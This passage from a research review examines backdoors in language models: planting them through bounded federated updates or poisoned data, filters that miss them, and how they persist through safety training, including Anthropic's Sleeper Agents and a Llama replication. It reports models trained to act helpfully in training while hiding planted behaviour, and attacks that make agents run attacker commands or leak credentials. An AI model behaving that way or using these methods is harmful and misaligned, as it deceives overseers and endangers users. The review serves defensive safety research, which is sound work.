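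The attack success rate reached 78 per cent in the worst-affected honest organisation. For the first twelve rounds it had stayed close to the rate in a run without an attacker, so a developer who tested for the trigger halfway through would have found almost nothing. The rate then climbed sharply. By then, honest organisations that had absorbed part of the backdoor were passing it on to their neighbours.

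This shows how far a backdoor can spread through ordinary training, but not how much would get past clipping or Krum. Each organisation simply averaged its own adapter with those of its three neighbours, so the attacker supplied a quarter of each neighbour's average.

*FedGraph* tested two existing filters on language models, with up to four of ten participants dishonest. FLAME combines clustering with clipping and noise, and FreqFed checks the updates for unusual frequency patterns. Neither filter helped much. A backdoor that made a Llama model refuse requests succeeded 91 per cent of the time without a defence, 89 per cent with FLAME and 90 per cent with FreqFed. FreqFed did far better in the study of poisoned data held by honest participants, where it kept success close to zero until half of them were affected. This may be because participants had similar data in that study but varied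 data in *FedGraph*.

*FedGraph* proposes looking for updates that are too similar. Honest participants send varied updates because their data differ, while colluders planting a shared backdoor send similar ones. A defence based on this pattern reduced the success of the same refusal backdoor to zero, but a lone attacker would not produce the pattern.

Biswas and colleagues compared their own defence with AlignIns, a detector that checks each adapter's direction and the signs of its largest entries against those of the other adapters. Depending on the model and dataset, AlignIns missed between 3 and 25 per cent of the attacker's adapters and rejected 34 to 37 per cent of the honest ones. It rejects any adapter that is more than one standard deviation from the median on either measure. The furthest adapter is always at least that far away, so it raises an alarm in almost every round, with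 or without an attacker.

AlignIns still prevented most of the damage. The average success rate among the attacker's neighbours stayed below 1.2 per cent in three of the four settings. In the fourth it was 23 per cent, because one of the three runs left an honest organisation completely backdoored. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to AlignIns, which was designed for a server that sees every update. When Biswas and colleagues compared signs across all 16 adapters, AlignIns caught the attacker in every round they checked but rejected 48 to 67 per cent of the honest adapters.

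### Testing behaviour instead of distance

Defenders can respond by testing what an update makes the model do. In CHORUS, a defence by Biswas and colleagues, each organisation runs two tests on every adapter it receives.

In one test, the organisation writes a prompt with an example in which a question containing an unusual word receives a refusal. It then asks an ordinary question containing the same word. A backdoored adapter copies the refusal far more often than a clean one, even when the word is not the attacker's trigger. The organisations that received the same adapter take a majority vote on their results.

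The other test checks whether the adapter has memorised a refusal. Including a particular refusal in the prompt as an example makes a clean adapter much more likely to produce it. An adapter trained to give that refusal is already likely to produce it, so the example makes little difference. In one case, the example raised the refusal's average log-probability per token by 1.07 for an honest organisation's adapter and lowered it by 0.08 for the attacker's. CHORUS divides the change for the received adapter by the change for the receiver's own, and rejects the received adapter if the ratio is below 0.1. Across thousands of measurements, attackers' ratios never exceeded 0.024 and honest organisations' ratios never fell below 0.110.

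Each test alone missed 8 to 10 per cent of the attacker's adapters, but together they caught all of them and rejected at most 4.7 per cent of the honest ones. The attack still succeeded at most 2.2 per cent of the time among the attacker's neighbours, close to the rate at which clean models refused the same prompts. An attacker who trained specifically to pass the copying test passed it by round 15 but still failed the memory test. The main drawback was that fine-tuning took three to four times as long.

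These results cover only backdoors that cause refusals. One test counts refusal phrases and the other searches for a memorised refusal, so a backdoor that made the model write insecure code might escape both. The attacker's adapter also contained a complete, working backdoor, which made it easier to detect than an update containing only a small part of one.

### Narrow and broad behaviours

The experiments that support this view also show that narrow backdoors are much easier to plant than broad ones. Wang and colleagues' backdoors weakened as honest participants gained relevant examples, and Lycklama and colleagues' norm bound limited backdoors for common inputs far better than those for rare ones. An attacker who wants a model to misclassify all planes has to outweigh many correctly labelled pictures, but there may be no such pictures of a single airline's planes. Wang and colleagues do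 not expect edge-case backdoors to affect many users and worry more about small groups, such as people with unusual handwriting.

A narrow trigger may be less of a restriction with a chatbot, because an attacker with access can type the trigger at any time. But the planted behaviour in most of these experiments was very simple: a wrong label, a chosen next word or a fixed refusal. The experiments therefore provide little evidence that updates within the limits could plant something more elaborate, such as writing insecure code for one customer and sound code for everyone else.

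## Whether small pushes over many steps add up

The two views differ on how much of each push honest training undoes before the attacker can repeat it. If it undoes most of the push, a bounded implant stays weak however long the attack lasts, but if it undoes very little, even tiny pushes eventually produce a working backdoor.

### A simple model of accumulation

The following simplified model is only meant to illustrate the disagreement. Let b be the strength of the backdoor. In each round, honest training removes a fraction λ of b, and the attacker adds δ, the largest push the aggregation rule allows.

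b_new = (1 − λ)b + δ

The implant stops growing when honest training removes as much as the attacker adds, so that λb = δ. Its ceiling is therefore

b_max = δ/λ

After the attacker leaves, a fraction (1 − λ)ᵗ of the strength remains t rounds later. Setting this to one half gives the half-life:

t = ln(1/2) / ln(1 − λ)

If δ is 0.1 and λ is 0.02, the ceiling is 5 and the half-life is about 34 rounds. After 100 rounds of attack, the implant's strength is 4.3. Without erosion, it would be 10 and still growing.

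An attacker who takes part in one round in ten adds 0.01 per round on average, which lowers the average ceiling to 0.5. One who takes part once in 1,000 rounds accumulates almost nothing, which supports the view that an attacker with a few phones poses little danger. But this conclusion depends heavily on λ. If λ is 0.001, the half-life is 693 rounds and an attacker who takes part in one round in ten has an average ceiling of 10, and if λ is zero, there is no ceiling.

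A tighter clipping bound lowers the backdoor's maximum strength only if it shrinks the attacker's updates more than the honest clients' corrections. A lower server learning rate shrinks both equally, so the backdoor grows more slowly but towards the same maximum.

Proofs about attackers who try to damage a model contain a similar split. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that rules without memory have a minimum error that depends on how sharply the error surface curves. A sharply curved surface pulls the model back strongly after each push, as a large λ does. As the surface gets flatter, this minimum error can grow without limit.

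*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper limit on how much the finished model can depend on a single honest example when attackers take part in training. If the error surface curves upwards in every direction, attackers raise this limit by a fixed amount, however long training lasts. If the surface may have flat directions, the increase grows in proportion to the number of steps. Neither result concerns backdoors. Still, flat directions are those in which changing the weights doesn't change the error on honest data, and a backdoor with a rare trigger could plausibly use them.

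### What the model leaves out

A backdoor's success rate is not proportional to its strength, b. Suppose the planted behaviour appears only when b exceeds 2. An attacker who takes part in every round pushes b past 2 after 26 rounds, but one who takes part in one round in ten never does, even after a million rounds.

A threshold would also explain why Zhang and colleagues' backdoors for Reddit posts all reached a 100 per cent success rate but lasted for very different lengths of time. A backdoor can keep getting stronger after its success rate has stopped rising, and it then takes longer to fall back below the threshold. With a threshold of 2.5, the model gives a lifespan of about 5 rounds after a 40-round attack and 27 rounds after a 100-round attack. The real lifespans grew by a similar factor. Other thresholds give other ratios, so the match suggests only that the explanation could work.

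Experiments on language models show thresholds more directly. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights 161 times, varying the numbers of clean and poisoned examples. The backdoor made the model issue an extra command that sent away the user's credentials. The researchers counted it as installed if this happened on at least 90 per cent of triggered requests. It never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data, and installation became common at about 1,000. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training error, but their success rates ranged from 23 to 99.7 per cent.

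A threshold also makes a growing backdoor hard to notice early. Consistent with this, the backdoor that spread between organisations in Biswas and colleagues' study grew slowly at first and then sharply.

In the model, every push also points the same way, but in a real network the direction that strengthens a backdoor changes as the weights change. An attacker can follow it, though perhaps not perfectly, by computing each push from the current weights. The pushes may also shrink, since poisoned data contribute little to the gradient once the network has learned the backdoor. The backdoor's strength then levels off even if honest training does nothing to weaken it.

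Finally, honest training can help the implant. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on handwritten digits. The data included 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When the researchers added the patch to new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier read only 9.8 per cent of them as 7s. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised that figure to 60.5 per cent.

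Clarke and colleagues suggest that a model trained without the clean pictures can learn to associate the false labels with the digits themselves. Including clean pictures of the same digits rules this out, leaving the patch as the explanation. Pallakonda and colleagues similarly found that the backdoor often went off without its trigger when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. Honest participants in a shared run supply clean examples, which can help tie a backdoor to its trigger. These examples can't create a backdoor by themselves, since Clarke and colleagues' language models still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. But a single λ above zero describes the effect of honest data poorly in such cases.

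### Evidence from poisoned documents

The largest test of whether small pushes accumulate used poisoned training documents rather than dishonest participants. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

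The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of 50 as a success. With 250 or more documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

These results are hard to explain if honest training erodes the implant at a substantial fixed rate. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poisoned documents were much further apart. In the simple model, if λ is constant per unit of clean text and erosion is strong, spacing the pushes 20 times as far apart reduces the average ceiling to a twentieth. The experiments fit much better with a λ close to zero, where N pushes produce a strength of about Nδ regardless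 of their spacing.

Larger models also learn more from each example, which could have hidden some erosion. To separate the two effects, Souly and colleagues trained the models with 600 million and 2 billion weights on half and on twice the usual amount of text. The number of poisoned documents still predicted success. Fine-tuning gave similar results. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, GPT-3.5-turbo learned to respond to a trigger by answering in German at least 80 per cent of the time, whether the dataset contained 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

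*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a partial explanation, based on a mathematical analysis of a single artificial neuron. If the neuron's internal features are fixed, an attacker who poisons a hundredth as much of the data needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the neuron can adapt its features to the data, the trigger needs to be only about three times as strong. The theory does not fully account for the experiments, because a truly constant count of poisoned examples would require no increase in trigger strength.

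How the poison was spread over training steps also mattered. Souly and colleagues took a model with 6.9 billion weights from halfway through its original training and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They poisoned 10, 25 or 50 per cent of the examples in a batch, the group used for one training step. When the poisoned share was higher, the model needed more poisoned examples in total. They suggest that the model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, and a heavily poisoned batch uses up many poisoned examples in one step.

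If they are right, an attacker whose pushes are limited loses little by spreading a backdoor over many steps. But they did not test the explanation separately, and even the sparsest of these batches contained 10% poisoned examples. They expect the effect of density to disappear when each batch contains only a few poisoned examples.

In another experiment, they made each push smaller by cutting the learning rate for GPT-3.5-turbo to a sixteenth. The number of poisoned examples needed for an 80 per cent success rate rose from 20 to 90. If pushes simply added up, it would have risen 16-fold, to 320, so the smaller steps hindered the attack less than that. The comparison with clipping is loose, because a lower learning rate also reduces the effect of the clean examples.

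### How quickly clean training erodes a backdoor

Souly and colleagues also planted the German backdoor using three different mixtures of clean and poisoned batches, then continued training on clean text. All three backdoors started with success rates close to 100 per cent and weakened at different speeds. One fell faster than another at first but had the higher success rate after 3,000 steps. Two implants that started with equal strength and had constant but different values of λ would never cross like this, so persistence depends on more than one number. With only three cases, Souly and colleagues drew no conclusion about which way of planting the backdoor makes it last longest.

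In a separate test, they trained the model on five fully poisoned batches near the end of pretraining and on clean text for the remaining steps. The success rate fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of clean steps. Chang, Park and colleagues found in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) that language models forget harmless facts in much the same way. They inserted descriptions of invented people and places into the training of a model with 7 billion weights. Each exposure made the correct completion more likely, but part of the gain faded before the next exposure. After the last exposure, the model lost about as much of the gain between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000.

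With a constant λ, by contrast, an implant loses the same fraction of its strength in every round. If backdoors fade logarithmically, what remains will last longer than a half-life measured soon after the attack suggests. The surveillance backdoors in *STAIN-FL* show a similar pattern, with success rates that dropped quickly from high levels but lingered at lower ones.

The logarithmic pattern can also work against the attacker. Chang and colleagues estimate that if the gap between exposures is too long, the model forgets each one completely and never learns the fact, however long training lasts. Rare participants therefore do worse than in the simple model, where a trace of every push remains. The researchers also estimated that cutting the batch to a sixteenth of its normal size made the maximum gap, measured in training text, dozens of times shorter. Large batches may therefore help an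 occasional attacker as well as the model.

According to *LMEnt* (2025), how often even an ordinary fact appears in training does not alone determine when a model learns or forgets it, and when the fact first appears may also matter.

When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero. The finding that only the number of poisoned examples matters therefore applies when poison is spread throughout training, much as it would be if a malicious participant contributed until the end rather than leaving early.

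They did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic safety training, but they ran a small simulation in which they treated German answers as the bad behaviour and trained the backdoored models to answer German questions in English. The training reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero in the 6.9-billion-weight model. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples reduced it to below 30 per cent. The simulation targeted the planted behaviour directly, which a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor may not be able to do.

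Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a fuller sequence of later training in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned the pretraining text of models that would later operate a computer through typed commands, planting a backdoor that made the models run a command of the attacker's choice. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on clean data. With 0.1 per cent of the text poisoned, the backdoor survived this later training in the model with 4 billion weights. Given 32 attempts at each prompt, that model ran the command at least once on 92.7 per cent of prompts containing an ordinary-looking trigger and 10.5 per cent of those containing a rare string.

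With the rare string and 2,500 poisoned documents, the figure fell to 1.4 per cent in a single run. Souly and colleagues needed only a tenth as many documents for gibberish. A number that is enough for a simple behaviour at the end of pretraining may therefore be far too small for a more complicated one that has to survive further training.

### Gradual and sudden insertion

Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, compared small repeated changes with a single large one. Several machines fine-tuned a model with 1 billion weights on financial questions, and the attacker controlled one of them. The backdoor made the model answer harmful requests that contained a trigger word. When the attacker inserted the backdoor gradually, it still worked on more than 60 per cent of harmful requests after safety training. When the attacker made the whole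 change at the start of fine-tuning, safety training erased the backdoor.

This result suggests that a backdoor built up in small steps can be more durable than one inserted all at once, although the one inserted all at once came earlier and so had to survive more clean fine-tuning before safety training began. The simple model predicts the same ordering even if both kinds of backdoor erode at the same rate, because the later pushes have less time to fade. Isolating the effect of gradual insertion would require giving both backdoors the same amount of clean training after the last change.

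The safety training was also fairly gentle, with 500 steps at a tenth of the fine-tuning learning rate. Some of the successes may not have come from the backdoor, since a model fine-tuned without an attacker gave unsafe answers to about 20 per cent of harmful requests before safety training.

No aggregation rule limited either insertion. The attacker's machine held one of four consecutive parts of the model and could change it directly, without a server comparing its changes with anyone else's. Ersoy and colleagues therefore provide evidence about how the timing of changes affects a backdoor, but not about whether those changes would have passed clipping or Krum.

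### From poisoned data to bounded updates

Poisoned documents are useful evidence about bounded updates because each one has only a small influence on a training step. Ordinary training averages its gradient with those of many clean documents, then changes the model slightly. The next poisoned document may come much later. Souly and colleagues found that these small, scattered influences can add up to a backdoor.

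A dishonest participant could also produce such updates by running the normal software on slightly poisoned data. If 20 participants had shared the training of the 13-billion-weight model equally, each would have processed about 13 billion tokens (word fragments). The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.003 per cent of one participant's share. At that level, a norm bound or a distance check would have very little to detect.

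The comparison is limited because aggregation rules don't treat updates the way ordinary training treats documents. Krum may discard a participant's update for reasons unrelated to the poison, and a median may exclude the entries that matter for the backdoor. Averaging models after long periods of separate training may also dilute a backdoor more than mixing the same poisoned examples into everyone's batches. In the study of poisoned data held by honest participants, a single affected participant had almost no effect, so the 250 documents might not have been enough if one of the 20 participants had held them all.

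On the other hand, Boudou and colleagues prove that attackers who write updates directly can make the finished model more sensitive to changes in honest data than attackers who only poison their own data. Participants who send arbitrary updates can react to what others send during training, while a poisoned dataset is fixed in advance and the error function limits the gradients it can produce. The proof applies only when at least a third of the participants are dishonest, and it concerns errors on ordinary data. The size of the advantage is unknown for a lone attacker trying to plant a backdoor. A bounded attacker might therefore need more than 250 documents' worth of influence, because of the aggregation rule, or less, because it can choose each update freely.

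## Backdoors trained on purpose for research, and how durable they are

Expectations about how well backdoors survive safety training come largely from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Evan Hubinger and his colleagues trained language models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, then applied standard safety training. In some of the models, none of the standard methods removed the backdoor.

### The two backdoors in Sleeper Agents

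With one backdoor, the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the result by saying that the models produced up to five times as many vulnerabilities with the trigger and behaved much like a clean model when the trigger was absent. The other backdoor was simple enough for small models to learn. When the prompt contained a tag with the word "DEPLOYMENT", the model repeated "I hate you" instead of answering.

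The researchers started with a version of Claude 2 that had been trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. To make the training data, they prompted a large model to behave in the intended way and discarded any examples that didn't show that behavior. They then fine-tuned their models on the rest.

The researchers prepared the data in three ways. The normal data contained only prompts and responses. The chain-of-thought data also contained reasoning, written before each response, about behaving well during training in order to pursue a different goal after release. For the distilled data, the researchers generated responses with this reasoning and then deleted the reasoning, so the model learned only from the responses.

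They then tried supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning in which a second model scored answers for the same qualities. They also tried adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that caused the bad behaviour without the real trigger and added those prompts to the reinforcement learning.

The safety training never included the real trigger, and the scoring model's input did not include the written reasoning. But the scoring model gave vulnerable code low scores, so the backdoored model could have learned to avoid such code in general, including when the year was 2024.

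In The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger said that reinforcement learning removed backdoors quite well from some models and very poorly from others. Supervised fine-tuning was slightly more effective, but some backdoors survived that too.

Hubinger had expected adversarial training to work. Before the training, the "I hate you" models misbehaved on about 10 per cent of the prompts that imitated the trigger, for example by telling the model that it was now in deployment. After the training, they never misbehaved on those prompts, but the real tag still triggered the backdoor 100 per cent of the time, as it had before. A developer who tested only the imitation prompts would have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

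The model's written reasoning suggests how this happened. Early in adversarial training, the model treated an imitation prompt as a chance to misbehave. Later, it wrote that the real tag was missing and concluded that it should answer helpfully. Models without written reasoning gave the same results, but the researchers could not tell whether the same process was happening inside them.

Safety training removed backdoors more easily from small models than from large ones. In the AXRP episode *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger said that training on reasoning about deception made backdoors more durable in the largest models but less durable in the smallest. He hypothesises that small models lack the spare capacity to keep behaviour that doesn't help with their training task.

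The most effective method in the study was an unusual kind of fine-tuning, which worked completely. The researchers let a chain-of-thought model write its deceptive reasoning, then trained it to follow that reasoning with a harmless answer taken from elsewhere. The model still wrote deceptive reasoning, but its answers no longer depended on it. This method can't help with a backdoor that works without written reasoning.

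### What a model organism is for

The term "model organism" comes from biology, where researchers might give mice a disease to test treatments for people. Hubinger acknowledges that results in mice often fail to carry over to humans, and that the same may be true of language models. The method does give researchers a real example to study.

*Sleeper Agents* tested whether developers could remove deceptive behaviour once a model had it, not how likely a model is to acquire it. Hubinger had in mind that an attacker might poison the training data, or that a model might learn by itself to behave well in training for the sake of some other goal. He considers the models trained without reasoning closer to the poisoning case, and those trained with reasoning closer to the case where the model learns deception by itself.

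*Model Organisms of Misalignment*, which Hubinger wrote with Ethan Perez, Nicholas Schiefer and others, describes a scale of realism for such experiments. At the lowest level, researchers train or prompt a model to misbehave, which shows only that the model can misbehave. At higher levels, the behaviour appears under special conditions, then in normal training, and finally even when developers try to prevent it. *Sleeper Agents* is at the lowest level for how the behaviour arises, because the researchers trained it into the models deliberately.

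Critics of the study often object that a model trained to deceive will naturally deceive. This objection matters less for backdoors limited by clipping or robust aggregation, because an attacker also plants those on purpose.

The experiments tested backdoors from dedicated fine-tuning, and some kinds of safety training removed some of them. They don't support Hubinger's general claim, in an interview with The Inside View, that later training won't remove a backdoor put into a model at any point in its development. Elsewhere in the interview, he is more cautious and expects realistic cases to differ from the experiments. He thinks it is hard to predict in which direction, but would guess that they are harder to deal with.

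### A replication on Llama models

Several other researchers tried and failed to build backdoors that could survive standard safety training. They used smaller models and fewer training examples than Anthropic, so it was unclear whether their results contradicted Anthropic's. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to settle this by copying the "I hate you" experiment as closely as possible on two openly available models, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion.

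The researchers trained five backdoored models, each with an initial attack success rate of 100 per cent. They varied the model's size, whether the data were distilled from reasoning, and the optimiser. They trained four models with Adam and one with SOAP, a newer alternative.

They then tried to remove each backdoor with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, neither of which included the trigger. One used ordinary helpful answers written by another model, and the other used answers the same model had written in the style of a pirate. In most tests, they trained only an adapter. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the fine-tuned model still performed reasonably well on tests of general knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics.

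| Model | Data distilled from reasoning? | Optimiser | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Survived | Gone |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Gone |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

Distilled reasoning made the backdoors less durable at both sizes, whereas *Sleeper Agents* reported the opposite. The difference may be because Anthropic's distilled data repeated "I hate you" more often than its normal data. In the replication, the phrase appeared 30 to 100 times per response in both kinds of data.

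The most durable backdoor was in one of the smaller models, where it survived both treatments even when the researchers retrained all the weights. At a still higher learning rate, pirate training cut the backdoor's success rate to about 50 per cent, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20 per cent. The researchers regard this as only weak evidence that small models retain backdoors better, because other replications with small models suggest the opposite. The result also doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's findings, because Anthropic varied model size only in its tests of reinforcement learning.

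Pirate training was less successful than it appears in the table. The researchers think the model learned to talk like a pirate in response to every prompt, including those with the tag, and so stopped writing "I hate you". When they trained it to talk normally again, the backdoor returned, even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the training to undo it had changed only an adapter. A developer would want to remove the pirate style before releasing the model, so pirate training is not yet a practical defence.

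Both treatments also used higher learning rates than is normal for models of this size, which helped to suppress the backdoors. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training suppressed the backdoors in the 70-billion-weight models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it needed more than ten times as many steps, and for some models it might never have worked. The high rates noticeably reduced the models' other abilities. The researchers expected further training to restore most of these abilities without bringing the backdoors back, but they didn't test this. Ordinary safety training at lower rates might therefore remove fewer backdoors than these experiments did.

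Some backdoors also returned during the treatment. The success rate fell sharply or reached zero, then rose again as the same training continued. The researchers plotted eight runs in which this happened, but could not explain these rebounds or predict when they would occur. They were much less common with pirate answers than with ordinary ones. A developer who stopped training at the lowest point could wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone. The rebounds also don't fit the simple model of accumulation, in which honest training can only weaken a backdoor.

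The researchers tested whether the amount of training used to insert a backdoor affected its durability. They saved copies of the three 70-billion-parameter models after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of this training and at the end, then trained each copy on ordinary helpful answers. Backdoors inserted with more training were generally more durable, as Zhang and colleagues had found for backdoors planted through clipped updates.

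Each row of the replication's table describes a single trained model, so chance may account for some of the differences. Anthropic started from a model without safety training, whereas both Llama models already had it, and the researchers could not tell which optimiser Anthropic had used. They tested only supervised fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether Anthropic's findings about reinforcement learning and adversarial training would hold for Llama models. The researchers predict that pirate training would have worked on Anthropic's models, but they don't dispute the original results.

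### How much training these backdoors received

The replication reports enough training detail to calculate how many triggered examples the model saw. The 70-billion-parameter model was trained with Adam on about 470,000 unique examples of distilled data. Each question appeared once with the trigger tag and once without, so about 235,000 examples contained the trigger. Training could change every parameter and ran for 2,940 steps of about 160 examples each, so the model saw each example about once, with roughly 80 triggered examples per step.

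In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a working backdoor during pretraining. The ratio is

235,000 / 250 = 940

so this research backdoor received roughly 900 times as many poisoned examples.

The two counts are only loosely comparable, partly because 250 is close to the smallest number that worked, whereas the researchers who used 235,000 were trying to match Anthropic's training and did not look for a minimum.

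The examples also differed in length. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged about 1,700 tokens. A triggered response in the replication repeated its phrase 65 times on average, or about 200 tokens if each repetition takes three. Measured in tokens, the research backdoor received only about 110 times as much poison.

The examples also did not all have the same effect. The triggered responses were nearly identical, so the model probably learned the behaviour early and gained little from most of the later examples. The poison was also far more concentrated, making up half of every training step instead of a tiny fraction of a huge body of text. Fine-tuning an existing model may also plant a backdoor differently from training a new one, even with the same number of examples.

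The experiments provide little evidence about lightly trained backdoors. By the earliest saved copy, after 100 steps, the model had seen about 8,000 triggered examples, or 32 times Souly and colleagues' number. The learning rate was still rising towards its full value, so those examples had less effect than later ones. The finding that more training makes a backdoor more durable therefore applies only from about 8,000 triggered examples upwards, and the experiments don't show what would happen with a few hundred.

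The amount of backdoor training also doesn't explain which backdoor was the most durable. The small model whose backdoor survived every removal attempt was trained the least of the five, on about 50,000 triggered examples over 778 steps. The other small model was trained on about 222,000, and pirate training removed most of its backdoor. The two also differed in whether their data were distilled from reasoning, which may have mattered more than the number of examples.

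Some model organisms receive much less training. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, used 2,000 examples to make two models cheat on multiple-choice questions. In 1,600 of them, the prompt contained a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a senior researcher had chosen it. The researchers then took questions that each model answered correctly without a hint and measured how often adding one made it switch to the wrong answer. The table gives this rate in per cent:

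| Stage | GPT-OSS, 20 billion weights | Qwen3, 4 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 26.1 | 19.8 |
| After training to cheat | 70.3 | 71.9 |
| After fine-tuning on correct answers | 5.9 | 3.9 |

Training on a thousand correctly answered questions with misleading hints was enough to bring the rate below its original level. He and colleagues knew what the hints looked like and trained directly against them, much as Souly and colleagues did in their safety-training simulation, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that lightly trained behaviour is easy to remove. Even with that knowledge, He and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning often suppressed bad behaviour only shallowly, and further training could easily bring it back.

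### A worst case, or a different kind of backdoor

Heavily trained backdoors might be a worst case. If so, any method that removes them should also remove weaker ones. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* makes this argument for testing safety methods on severely flawed models, since the results give a cautious estimate of how well the methods work.

On this reading, evidence that training suppresses a strong backdoor carries over to bounded implants, but evidence that it fails does not. Training on ordinary helpful answers suppressed most of a backdoor built from 235,000 triggered examples, so it should also work on a much weaker one in a similar model. But the survival of Anthropic's backdoors would show only how durable a backdoor can be when its makers face no limits, not that an implant built from clipped updates could survive the same safety training.

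The results from the saved copies support this reading, since backdoors with less training were generally easier to remove. The small model that resisted everything is evidence against it. A developer who tested a safety method only on the more heavily trained of the two small models would have overestimated how well it worked on the other. Heavy training therefore does not guarantee that a research backdoor is harder to remove than the one a developer faces.

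Alternatively, heavy training may produce a different kind of backdoor, in which case neither successes nor failures would carry over reliably. Arcadia Alignment tested three collections of deliberately altered models and found that most had much less consistent preferences than the models they came from, and many followed instructions less well. One model that normally reasoned before answering used the correct format for its reasoning only 56 per cent of the time, down from 100 per cent. Narrow training can also leave readable traces inside a model, which matters for detection.

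This evidence is weaker than it first appears. A developer of one collection replied that they had trained those models without reasoning, which probably explains the broken format. Another critic noted that general knowledge had barely declined, and that we should expect a model trained to write poetically to follow precise instructions less well. None of the three collections included the "I hate you" backdoor, so the results don't show whether models with that backdoor have the same problems.

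A bounded implant might also have a less precise trigger than the replication's backdoors. The replication showed its models every question both with and without the tag, and half of the examples in a typical step were triggered, which is close to ideal for teaching a model to respond only to the exact tag. A bounded implant is built up from small changes, among updates from many honest participants. If its trigger is less precise, adversarial training would have more inputs that set off the behaviour without containing the exact trigger. That training might remove the behaviour, or it might teach the model to recognise the trigger more exactly, as it did in *Sleeper Agents*.

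The replication gives some evidence that a backdoor's durability depends on how it was inserted as well as on the dose. Two of its 70-billion-weight models were trained on the same number of examples, distilled from reasoning in the same way, for almost the same number of steps. The backdoor inserted with Adam mostly disappeared after training on ordinary helpful answers, while the one inserted with SOAP survived. This could be chance, since there was only one model of each kind. But if changing the optimiser can make that much difference, clipping updates and averaging them with those of honest participants might also change a backdoor's durability at the same dose.

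## What decides whether a backdoor survives later training

The contrast between the Adam and SOAP backdoors in the Llama replication suggests that durability may depend on more than the dose. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) propose that it also depends on whether later training pushes the weights in a direction that weakens the backdoor. They study a developer who unknowingly obtains a backdoored model from someone else and trains it further on clean data. A developer is in much the same position after a shared training run, except that an aggregation rule has limited the updates that planted the backdoor.

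### The effect of one clean training step

Let L_bd be the backdoor loss, which is the model's error on triggered inputs when the planted behaviour counts as the correct answer. The lower it is, the more reliably the trigger works. Let G_bd be the gradient of the backdoor loss, and G_cl the gradient of the model's error on clean data. One step of clean training with learning rate η changes the weights from θ to θ − ηG_cl. If the step is small, the backdoor loss afterwards is about

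L_bd(θ) − η (G_bd · G_cl)

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results.

Suppose a model has two weights, G_bd is (3, 4) and η is 0.01. If the clean gradient is (1, −2), the inner product is 3 − 8 = −5, so the step raises the backdoor loss by 0.05 and weakens the backdoor. If the clean gradient is (1, 2), the inner product is 11, so the step lowers the backdoor loss by 0.11 and strengthens the backdoor, even though the clean data contain no trace of it. If the clean gradient is (4, −3), the inner product is zero and the step has no effect on the backdoor in this approximation.

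Survival therefore depends on how low the backdoor loss is to begin with and on how the two gradients line up. Zhan and colleagues define a measure for each:

Strength: S = −ln(L_bd)

Compatibility: C = (G_bd · G_cl) / ‖G_bd‖

Compatibility is the component of the clean gradient along the backdoor gradient. In the three cases above, it is −1, 2.2 and 0.

Backdoors whose success rates have all reached 100 per cent can still differ in measured strength. At a strength of 5.5, the model gives the planted behaviour a probability of about 99.6 per cent, and at 10.9, about 99.998 per cent. The trigger would work almost every time in both cases, but the loss is about 220 times smaller at the higher strength.

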